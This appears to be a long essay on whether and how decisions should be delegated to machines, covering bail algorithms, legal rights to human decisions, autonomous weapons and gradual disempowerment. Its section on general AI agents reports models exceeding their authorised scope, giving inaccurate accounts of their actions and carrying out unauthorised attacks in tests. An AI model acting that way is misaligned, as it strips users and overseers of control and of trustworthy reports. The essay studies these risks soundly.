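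A machine might choose better for a person who doesn't believe that it would. Kirby finds that Raz gives conflicting answers about whether authority depends on such a belief. In some places, a person must reliably believe that an authority meets the conditions before it has authority over her, so that deferring is still an exercise of her own judgment. In others, a government with true beliefs about the good life could have authority over citizens who reject those beliefs. Kirby argues that Raz has to give up one of these positions.

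For machines, I think it is better to keep the requirement of reliable belief. It obliges a company to provide evidence that outsiders can examine. Otherwise, any company convinced of its product's merits could claim authority over customers who had no way to check. A passenger can form a reasonable belief about Waymo's driving on city streets because independent researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers. She can't do the same for an operator that publishes neither its mileage nor a description of its crashes.

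### Delegating as a way of deciding

A person may seem to lose some autonomy whenever she lets a machine decide. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff held a strong version of this view about human authority, claiming that it is incompatible with moral autonomy. Raz replied that autonomy does not require deciding every issue for oneself, and that a person may use her autonomy wisely by recognising that someone else should decide certain matters. In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) thinks this reply at most strikes a balance between authority and autonomy, leaving some tension between them.

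A climber who hires a mountain guide illustrates Raz's point. She chooses the mountain, the day and the guide, then follows the guide's directions. She makes fewer decisions than a climber who goes alone, but she reaches a summit that she chose and couldn't have reached without help. People also bind themselves in advance. A gambler can ask a casino to refuse him entry for a year. When the casino turns him away, it overrules what he wants that evening but carries out a decision he made when he was thinking more clearly.

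Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls apply this idea to AI in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). Under their "decide-to-delegate" model, people should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They may hand over a decision for a good reason, such as a machine's greater effectiveness, but they should be able to take it back. Machines could make most of the individual decisions under this model, as long as people control which ones.

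Delegation also offers an answer to the objection that a prediction is not a decision. A patient could name a predictor as her proxy while she is well, perhaps with her brother to approve its recommendations. Participants in the Singapore experiment suggested this kind of arrangement, and also a machine that would defend their stated wishes if the family disagreed. If the patient later falls into a coma, the machine's output is still only a prediction, but she has decided that it should count. A hospital could not give it that standing by installing the same software for everyone.

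The hardest cases for this view are those in which a person can't change her mind. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abolish it. The casino ban is much easier to accept because it covers one activity and ends after a year. The patient in a coma can't revoke her choice of proxy either, but she couldn't decide for herself even without one. By contrast, a healthy person who gave a machine permanent control of her money would be shutting out a later self who was able to decide. Such contracts should at least expire, so that she has to choose again.

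Delegation can also go wrong without the climber noticing. Suppose the guide takes a commission from a mountain hut and always finds a reason to stop there. The climber still consents each morning, but she is mistaken about what she is consenting to. Raz rules this out by also requiring an authority to base its directives on the reasons that apply to the people it directs. A shopping assistant that ranks products by the seller's payment fails this condition, even if its suggestions are often good. Wheeler points out that one can control a self-controlling agent by arranging the circumstances to which it responds, so the climber might be steered while making every choice herself. The nine changes of mind in Singapore could have come from honest persuasion or from this kind of steering, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

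Finally, she may keep the right to take a decision back but become unable to use it. After a machine has managed her money for twenty years, she might not know what a pension is, and the machine's provider could raise its fees knowing that she won't leave. Quigley argues in *Against Deference to Authority* that people are better served by habits of obedience, which they can break, than by treating an authority's directives as excluding their own reasons. With that attitude, she would follow the machine routinely but stop when something looked wrong, which would reduce the danger. She has to know enough to notice, so once a year she might work out her own budget before looking at the machine's.

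## Decisions made about other people

A patient may refuse an operation that would save her life, because the life is hers. Judges, managers and benefits officials have no comparable right to decide badly about defendants, employees and claimants. They hold their authority for other people's sake, so if a machine would judge those people more accurately, the decision-makers' autonomy is no reason to reject it. Any good reason to reject it has to concern the people being judged or the public.

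### Predicting who will come back to court

Bail is probably the best case for letting a machine judge people. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge only has to predict what the defendant would do if released, not decide guilt or punishment. New York law limited the question further, to whether the defendant would come back to court. The law had therefore set the goal and left only a prediction to make, and formulas have usually matched or beaten experts at prediction.

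*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulates courts releasing defendants in order of an algorithm's predictions. Crime could fall by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or jailing could fall by up to 41.9% with no more crime. In the New York results, "crime" means failing to appear in court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) give the details in a working paper with the same title and slightly different figures. They used records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained the algorithm on each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, then tested it on cases not used in training. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges jailed 264, and 113 of the others missed a court date. If the algorithm had chosen which 264 to jail, about 85 of the others would have missed a date. It could also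 have jailed only about 154 people without increasing the number who missed a date above 113.

Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data come from the same decision system that researchers want to improve. Suppose judges jail every young man with a gang tattoo, but the data don't record tattoos. The young men they release will look fairly safe, and an algorithm trained on their cases will recommend releasing the ones with tattoos too.

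The researchers first assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption fails if judges noticed something like the tattoos, so the researchers also made a comparison that doesn't rely on it. Cases reach New York judges more or less at random, and some judges are much stricter than others. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of theirs and had 9.9% less crime. The behaviour of the defendants released by the most lenient judges was on record, so the researchers could simulate jailing the ones the algorithm ranked as riskiest. Jailing only 2.8 percentage points more defendants this way would have given the same 9.9% reduction.

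They also tested the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. Even then, the algorithm would have reduced crime by about 14% at the same jailing rate, or jailing by about 19% at the same crime rate.

Judges seem to do worse partly because they are inconsistent. When the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, it ranked defendants better than the judges did. Judges see things that aren't in the records, such as a defendant's demeanour, but on average this information appears to have misled them.

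### What the simulation leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues say that their figures don't describe a policy of letting algorithms decide. The simulation assumes that courts follow the ranking every time. It doesn't test whether judges who had the ranking as advice would do better still, as the performance argument requires. (The judges did have a simple six-item checklist, though they seem to have given it little weight.)

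The simulation also leaves out some things a judge might reasonably care about, such as whether a defendant has a job to lose or children at home. It does include race. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would have jailed. When the researchers made the algorithm match the racial makeup of the defendants the judges jailed, it lost almost none of its advantage.

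Courts record whether a defendant misses a court date, but many risk scores instead predict new offences, which nobody observes directly. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that the designers of these scores use arrests as a substitute. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they will arrest its residents more often for the same behaviour, and the score will exaggerate how dangerous those residents are.

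Bail is also unusual in depending so heavily on one prediction. When sentencing, judges consider deterrence, retribution and remorse as well, so Kleinberg and colleagues warn against concluding that an algorithm that predicts reoffending better would also sentence better. Employers also want several things from an employee, and they learn how well an applicant performs only if they hire that person.

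Field trials of simpler scores have been less encouraging. The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions use, scores defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received the assessment in a random selection of cases. The assessment didn't measurably improve the judge's decisions.

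The assessment never decided cases by itself in the trial, but the researchers could calculate limits on how well it would have done. Relying on it alone would have meant cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the unaided judge, and much of the increase would have fallen on people who would have behaved well without cash bail. These were interim data, and the assessment is much cruder than the New York algorithm, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they do show that "algorithms beat judges" is too broad a claim.

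In Utah, the same assessment was more lenient than judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,855 cases there, again with random assignment. Judges released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they decided unaided and 24% when they had the assessment. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on how bad one thinks unnecessary cash bail is.

Imai and colleagues also identify a general fault in risk scores. A score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but the judge needs to know what bail would change. Suppose two defendants are equally likely to be rearrested if released, and cash bail would stop only the first from offending. They get the same score, but the judge has a reason to demand bail only from the first. Bail could even make a third defendant more likely to offend, for example if he can't pay, stays in jail and loses his job. The fault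 matters less for the New York results, since a defendant in jail can't miss his court date, but it matters a great deal when the intervention is a fine, a treatment programme or a visit from a social worker.

### Reasons a person can contest

Even if a machine is more accurate than a human, a person it decides against may want to know why and to show that it was wrong. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only when someone looked into it. A system that is right 99% of the time still makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and its average accuracy doesn't help any of the people affected prove that the decision about them was wrong.

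One reply is that human decisions are often no easier to contest. The Utah judges set bail from paper files, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could say anything to them. The assessment came with a list of its nine inputs and the past events behind them. A defendant who could see that list could point out that one of the convictions belonged to somebody else, but he would find it much harder to show that a judge had been prejudiced by his appearance.

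This is a good reply when the complaint is about a wrong fact. But a defendant might admit that he missed a court date and explain that he was in hospital, which the formula does not take into account. Someone needs the time to listen to his reason and the power to accept it. An appeal to a person after the machine has decided could provide both, though a defendant may have spent days in jail by then, and people without lawyers may never appeal.

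Nevada's plan for unemployment claims shows how a human decision can lose these advantages. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), AI would draft rulings from hearing transcripts and evidence, which was supposed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign a draft they agreed with, but if they disagreed, they would have to revise it and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Agreeing would therefore be much less trouble. The claimant would get reasons signed by a person, but quite possibly nobody would have reasoned that way about her case.

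### Power that answers to the public

When the state judges people, the rest of the public also has a claim to understand and influence how it does so. The legal philosopher John Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms make or constrain public decisions. *The threat of algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) adapts David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund thought that knowing what to do doesn't give someone the right to rule, because others could reasonably refuse to accept that person's expertise as a reason to give them power. Danaher worries that algorithms will make good public decisions by methods that citizens can't follow or take part in.

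He considers two responses. People could resist by keeping opaque algorithms out of public decisions, but they would then give up whatever the algorithms do better. Or they could accommodate the algorithms by finding ways to keep up with them. He doubts either would work without risking other things people value about making decisions together.

According to *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. On this view, an opaque algorithm might be acceptable in an office that still gave citizens the information and remedies they were entitled to. This seems right, since most citizens can't follow how a central bank forecasts inflation either. But officials who don't understand an algorithm may be unable to provide that information or those remedies.

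The bail trials suggest that algorithms could also make power more accountable. For missed court dates in Wisconsin, the unaided judge clearly did better than the assessment if needlessly demanding cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to demand it from someone who then misses court. Judges have always weighed these two errors against each other, but mostly without stating a ratio that voters could object to. A legislature that adopts an algorithm can choose the ratio in public. But a single ratio then governs every case, and if a vendor sets it secretly, the public has less control than it had over many judges who disagreed.

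Public control can also make decisions worse. Flint, Michigan, had a very effective algorithm for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that in 2018 the city stopped using it under community pressure and returned to human judgment, after which it found far fewer defective pipes. Residents had a right to influence the decision, but some of them presumably kept bad pipes for longer as a result.

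### When nobody is to blame, or the wrong person

Accountability also means that somebody answers for a wrong decision. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make this difficult:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that goes on learning after its release may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.
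3. Nobody is then responsible for that behaviour, and it would be unfair to blame anyone.

The first premise is too strong. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but she can know that it might bite someone, and we can blame her for letting it loose. Similarly, an agency that uses a system it can't predict has chosen to take a risk. The second premise doesn't cover every machine. The Public Safety Assessment applies fixed rules that its designers can test in advance. Legislators can also make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was at fault. That compensates the victims, but some may also want a person to blame, and in some cases everyone may have taken reasonable care.

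The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would be blamed when an automated system failed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator instead protects the system and the company behind it, by taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

The aftermath of the Uber crash in Tempe fits this description well. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber had designed the job she failed at. The Nevada referee would be in a similar position if she signed a bad ruling after five minutes, because her signature would be on it.

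### Killing by a machine's decision

The objection to machine judgment is most serious when the decision is to kill. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the Human Rights Council on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and asked governments to suspend work on them. Some of his concerns were practical, such as whether a machine could recognise a soldier who was trying to surrender. He also thought better engineering might not be enough. On this view, a person should deliberate before anyone is killed, and a machine can't do so because it doesn't understand what the victim would lose.

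The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they don't panic or take revenge. If so, using them would save some civilians' lives, and it is hard to argue that relying on soldiers would show those civilians more respect. Critics of Heyns also point out that artillery shells kill people whom nobody has considered individually. He could answer that somebody at least judged that particular attack to be justified.

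If Heyns is right, no safety record could entitle a machine to decide to kill someone. Anyone who accepts his principle has to accept it even if autonomous weapons would halve civilian deaths, and many people would abandon it if the weapons saved enough lives. Nobody yet knows how the weapons would change the number of civilian deaths, because armies publish nothing comparable to Waymo's mileage and crash data. Heyns's objection applies to a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles only if someone might be aboard the target, because otherwise the gun isn't deciding that a person should die.

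### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the weapons debate began to demand "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- Tracking: the whole system of people and machines must respond to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
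- Tracing: it must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter jets out of dives, can meet both while the pilot is unconscious. It responds to pilots' wish to avoid the ground without having the system take over in ordinary flight, and its engineers understand it and can answer for it. MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, failed the tracking condition because it kept pushing the nose down when everyone on board had an overwhelming reason to avoid the ground.

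The tracing condition also explains what is wrong with a supervisor who merely signs. The Nevada referee knows that people will hold her responsible, but this is unfair if she doesn't know where the drafting system tends to go wrong. To meet the condition, the state would have to train her properly and give her more time, or make someone who understands the system responsible instead.

It is less clear whose reasons a bail algorithm should track. The legislature wants defendants to return to court, a judge may want to spare a family, and the defendant wants to go home. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions help detect a system that is outside everyone's control, but people must decide by other means who should control it.

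### Is there a right to a human decision?

A simpler proposal is to give everyone the right to have a person decide. Huq examines four possible grounds for such a right: that human decisions are more accurate overall, that the person affected has an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not properly reasoned or individualized, and that they harm wider society. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He also thinks the dispute is really about when people become involved, since people design the machines and can review their decisions afterwards.

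Huq would limit machines to decisions they are technically suited to, meaning those that officials make in large numbers and for which there is enough past data. These include welfare claims, hiring and the predictions used in bail and sentencing, but not much of what happens at trials. For these decisions he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision". In the usual statistical sense, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk do what it predicts. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a score that gave every defendant the average risk would be calibrated but useless. A person also can't tell from their own case whether a system is calibrated, so the right would have to include access to the system's record.

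The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq's position and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by machines. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legislators insist more strongly on a human in the loop as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

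Defenders of the right can answer that these fields are different. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that the flaws in human decisions don't show that machines decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. For example, a judge can take pity on a defendant, and sometimes should. Huq's supporters can reply that people also get angry, bored and prejudiced, and that New York judges' unrecorded impressions made their predictions worse. Both points can be true, because mercy isn't a prediction and the bail study didn't measure it.

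Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judges on grounds other than accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves, and a machine could never be a defendant. This captures something that people value in juries. But if the simulation is right, letting a machine decide bail could allow courts to jail about 110 fewer of every 1,000 defendants with no increase in missed court dates. It is hard to justify jailing that many extra people so that a fellow citizen can do the judging.

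If the right to a human decision exists to benefit the person being judged, perhaps she should be able to waive it. This would work badly for bail, because defendants would choose whichever judge, human or machine, was more lenient towards people like them. A welfare agency could let a machine approve claims but require a person to make every refusal. Approvals would be quick, but the agency would probably pay some claims it shouldn't, and its staff would need enough time to consider the refusals properly.

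### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

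An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. But Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes that there is no guidance on judging the quality of the human review that people can request.

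In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. The proposal is still pending. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, has gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant automated decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records, as long as people can get a human to intervene and can contest the result.

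Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, welfare, policing and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, reject the system's output and stop it from running. Ben Green questioned whether people can do what such policies require in practice. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

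American law on the subject is patchier. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing, but not to let it determine whether an offender could safely remain in the community. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on automated employment decisions in 2025, but in September 2026 the state banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire people. Such a ban still lets a manager follow a machine's recommendation, so how much it protects a worker depends on how seriously the manager considers the worker's case.

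The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 changes who is responsible for the machine's decisions instead of adding a human decision-maker. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible to the regulator for the car's behaviour and can face fines or lose its authorisation. The person in the seat must still take over if the car gives a proper warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. This closes much of the responsibility gap Matthias described and protects the person in the seat from the kind of blame Elish described. It would not have helped the operator in Tempe, because the Act's immunity covers only authorised self-driving cars, and hers was a prototype that still needed a driver.

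## General AI systems and the sum of many delegations

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, can do little more than order a pilot to climb or descend. Its designers knew every order it could give before regulators gave it any authority. A general AI agent is a program that receives a goal in ordinary language and works out its own steps, using tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a company's files. Nobody can list its possible actions in advance, so a person who gives it a task also has to decide which means it may use.

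### Skill and staying within authority

Suppose a man asks an agent to book the cheapest flight for his sister's visit. The cheapest fare is open only to members of an airline's club, so the agent enrols him, accepts the terms on his behalf and books the seat. He never authorised the membership, but a test that compared only fares would rank this agent above one that stopped to ask him.

Developers use "scope" to mean the tasks, tools and systems that a user has authorised for an agent. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests showed the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model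 "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

The model had improved in another respect, becoming less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. Such a trade-off could arise because users want an agent to find a way round difficulties, such as a program that crashes, but to stop at limits, such as a folder it has no permission to open. Training that rewards only finished tasks can encourage an agent to get past both.

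More capable models aren't always less restrained. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than its predecessor to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both results may be right, because the tests differed. An agent's restraint in one kind of work is weak evidence about its restraint in another.

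Each action must also meet a stricter standard when tasks are longer. If an agent oversteps its authority once in 1,000 actions on average, and its oversteps are independent, it will overstep at least once in about 10% of 100-action tasks and about 63% of 1,000-action tasks. A model that can finish longer tasks could therefore exceed its authority in a larger share of its tasks even if its rate per action stayed the same.

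Inaccurate reports make this worse because a user can't reverse an action he doesn't know about. He may think the agent is at step 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine always reports, when it is closer to step 9, where it reports only if it decides to.

A better test could penalise oversteps, but people often don't know their own limits until a case comes up. The man, for example, might have been glad of the membership. An agent that asked about everything would save him little time, so he would do better to require permission only for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as spending money, deleting files or signing contracts.

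### Who decides when a person signs

An agent can stay within its scope and still end up making most of the decisions. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, so people can presumably still redirect or stop it. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings, and an outside researcher might have rated the work differently. The percentage also doesn't show how often supervisors changed or rejected what Claude proposed.

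In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who knows little about the options usually does best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate recommends, which gives the subordinate real authority while the manager keeps formal authority. Park (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers still sign everything. If Claude considered 40 experiments and showed a supervisor three, it might have made most of the decision before the supervisor chose.

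Real authority can also move to machines because people are busy. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint on Anthropic's work. The company cited Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose writing a program takes four days and reviewing it takes one. If writing becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.4 days, and review accounts for 71% of the time instead of 20%. However fast the writing becomes, the job will take at least a day unless people review less. This gives the company a strong reason to shorten reviews, and its reviewers can lose real authority without anyone deciding that they should.

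The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still direct the work but companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would then be responsible for the output of 100 to 1,000 workers, far too much to check in full. People could set the aims and inspect a sample of the results, which might be enough if they, rather than the AI, chose the sample.

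A company that buys an AI system also takes on some of its maker's priorities. Park calls this "stacked delegation", because managers delegate judgment to a system whose limits the vendor has set. Park gave several models 20 decisions with two options each and tested whether a change in circumstances, such as a crisis, would reverse their recommendations. Park compared Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. After the training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the organisation had legitimate reasons to want a different one.

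The stronger a model's preference, the harder it is to shift. If a model normally recommends one option with probability p, reducing that to an even chance requires moving its behaviour by at least −½ ln[4p(1 − p)] nats. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0.51 nats when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99 and 2.76 when p is 0.999. If the vendor's training allows a movement of only 1 nat, users can reverse the recommendation when p is 0.9 but not when it is 0.99 or 0.999, however they word their requests.

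Such rigidity is often desirable, since a clever prompt shouldn't be able to get a model to approve fraud. Managers can also reject the advice, but they may not know when a recommendation reflects the vendor's priorities instead of the facts of the case, which leaves them little reason to object.

### How sensible handovers could add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if handovers like these spread through a whole society. They think people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

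1. Economies, cultures and states at present serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
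5. Failures spread from one institution to another, for example when companies use their profits to influence laws.
6. If enough institutions drift in this way, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and the loss may be permanent.

A government that depends on taxes from its workers has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble them. Governments also need soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and people sometimes refuse.

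Competition is said to push companies to hand decisions to AI. Suppose each of ten insurers can save £3 million a year by letting AI revise its rules for paying claims without human review, but each handover makes the industry harder to understand and correct, which costs every insurer £1 million a year. An insurer that hands over its rules nets £2 million, whatever the others do. But if all ten do it, each saves £3 million and loses £10 million. A rule preventing all ten from doing it would leave each £7 million better off. If the cost falls on policyholders instead, the insurers have no reason to want such a rule.

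This shows that the performance argument is incomplete, because it covers only one task at a time. The AI might revise each insurer's rules better than its staff did, by any measure of that task, but none of those measures would include the combined effect on people's ability to correct the industry.

### Objections to the argument

When earlier machines replaced workers, people found other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because those machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, while AI may come to outperform people at nearly all mental work, including any new work that appears. Their argument depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while institutions still needed many people, those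 people would keep much of their influence. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has not seen progress level off so far, according to The Decoder, but the company's business depends on continued progress.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no defining event, so there may be no obvious moment to act. Even if people notice the problem and use one institution to correct another, the correction can move the problem elsewhere, according to Kulveit and colleagues. For example, if a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on their work.

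Kulveit and colleagues also recall that tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes. That example can support either side, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Nobody has yet seen how a government behaves when it doesn't need them, although rentier states give some indication.

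Another objection is that people might be much richer in such a world and not mind having less influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen and call it relative disempowerment. Someone who cares only about comfort might be content with it, but her comfort would depend on institutions that could withdraw it without losing much themselves, and she would have no effective way to object.

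*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not disempower people, since they may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Evidence that people are delegating a lot therefore does not show that they have lost the means to stop. This seems correct. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible mechanism, but nobody has observed its last step.

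Expert opinion gives some support to the competitive part of the argument. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts put the chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause catastrophic harm at 16.6% if organisations took no additional precautions, and at between 5% and 10% if they took practical ones. They evidently think such competition can be restrained to some extent. These figures are averages of the experts' beliefs, and "catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than a permanent loss of control.

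### What people hand over to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about how individual users give up their judgment. It draws on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the research team worked at Anthropic or with the group behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, and two had helped write that paper.

They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, those in which a user handed moral judgments to the AI, and those in which a user handed it decisions or actions that depend on personal values. To protect privacy, AI models rated the conversations. In a check, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ratings on a four-level scale.

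Severe cases were rare. The potential for seriously false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe handovers of moral judgments and of personal decisions were each less common, though still above one in 10,000. When the researchers included moderate cases, the three problems together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development. In some of these conversations, users asked the AI to write every message to a romantic partner and appeared to send the text unchanged.

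These rates measure a conversation's potential effect on a user, so they include people who were content to delegate. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had done something that didn't fit their values, often sending a message they later regretted. A typical comment was "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because users who regret a message may never return to say so.

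Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, but much less often than average to those where they had already acted against their own values. A user's immediate approval is therefore poor evidence that handing over a decision was good for her. If a company trained its models on such approval alone, it might teach them to encourage dependence. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest neither reduced such behaviour nor increased it much.

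Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise also occurred within the personal topics where they were already most frequent, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain it. But people choose which conversations to rate, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. The study also covers only one company's product. Because it looks at each conversation separately, it can't show whether someone who asks for help with one message gradually stops writing her own.

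The study doesn't test whether institutions are becoming harder to steer, but Sharma and colleagues suggest a link. Before AI systems replace workers entirely, people working with AI will compete against people working without it. If the teams with AI win because they are faster, and their human members defer to the AI on questions of value, more of society's work will reflect values that nobody chose. How delegation spreads through a population is still largely unknown. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the open questions, along with whether delegating to AI makes people more or less honest and cooperative.

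### Keeping the ability to take decisions back

Handing decisions to a machine remains delegation only while people can take them back. Companies can sometimes do this quickly. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August once it had met new safety requirements. But OpenAI was stopping its own research, which its customers could do without for a few weeks. A hospital that uses AI to schedule surgery can't stop performing it for two weeks while it works out what to do.

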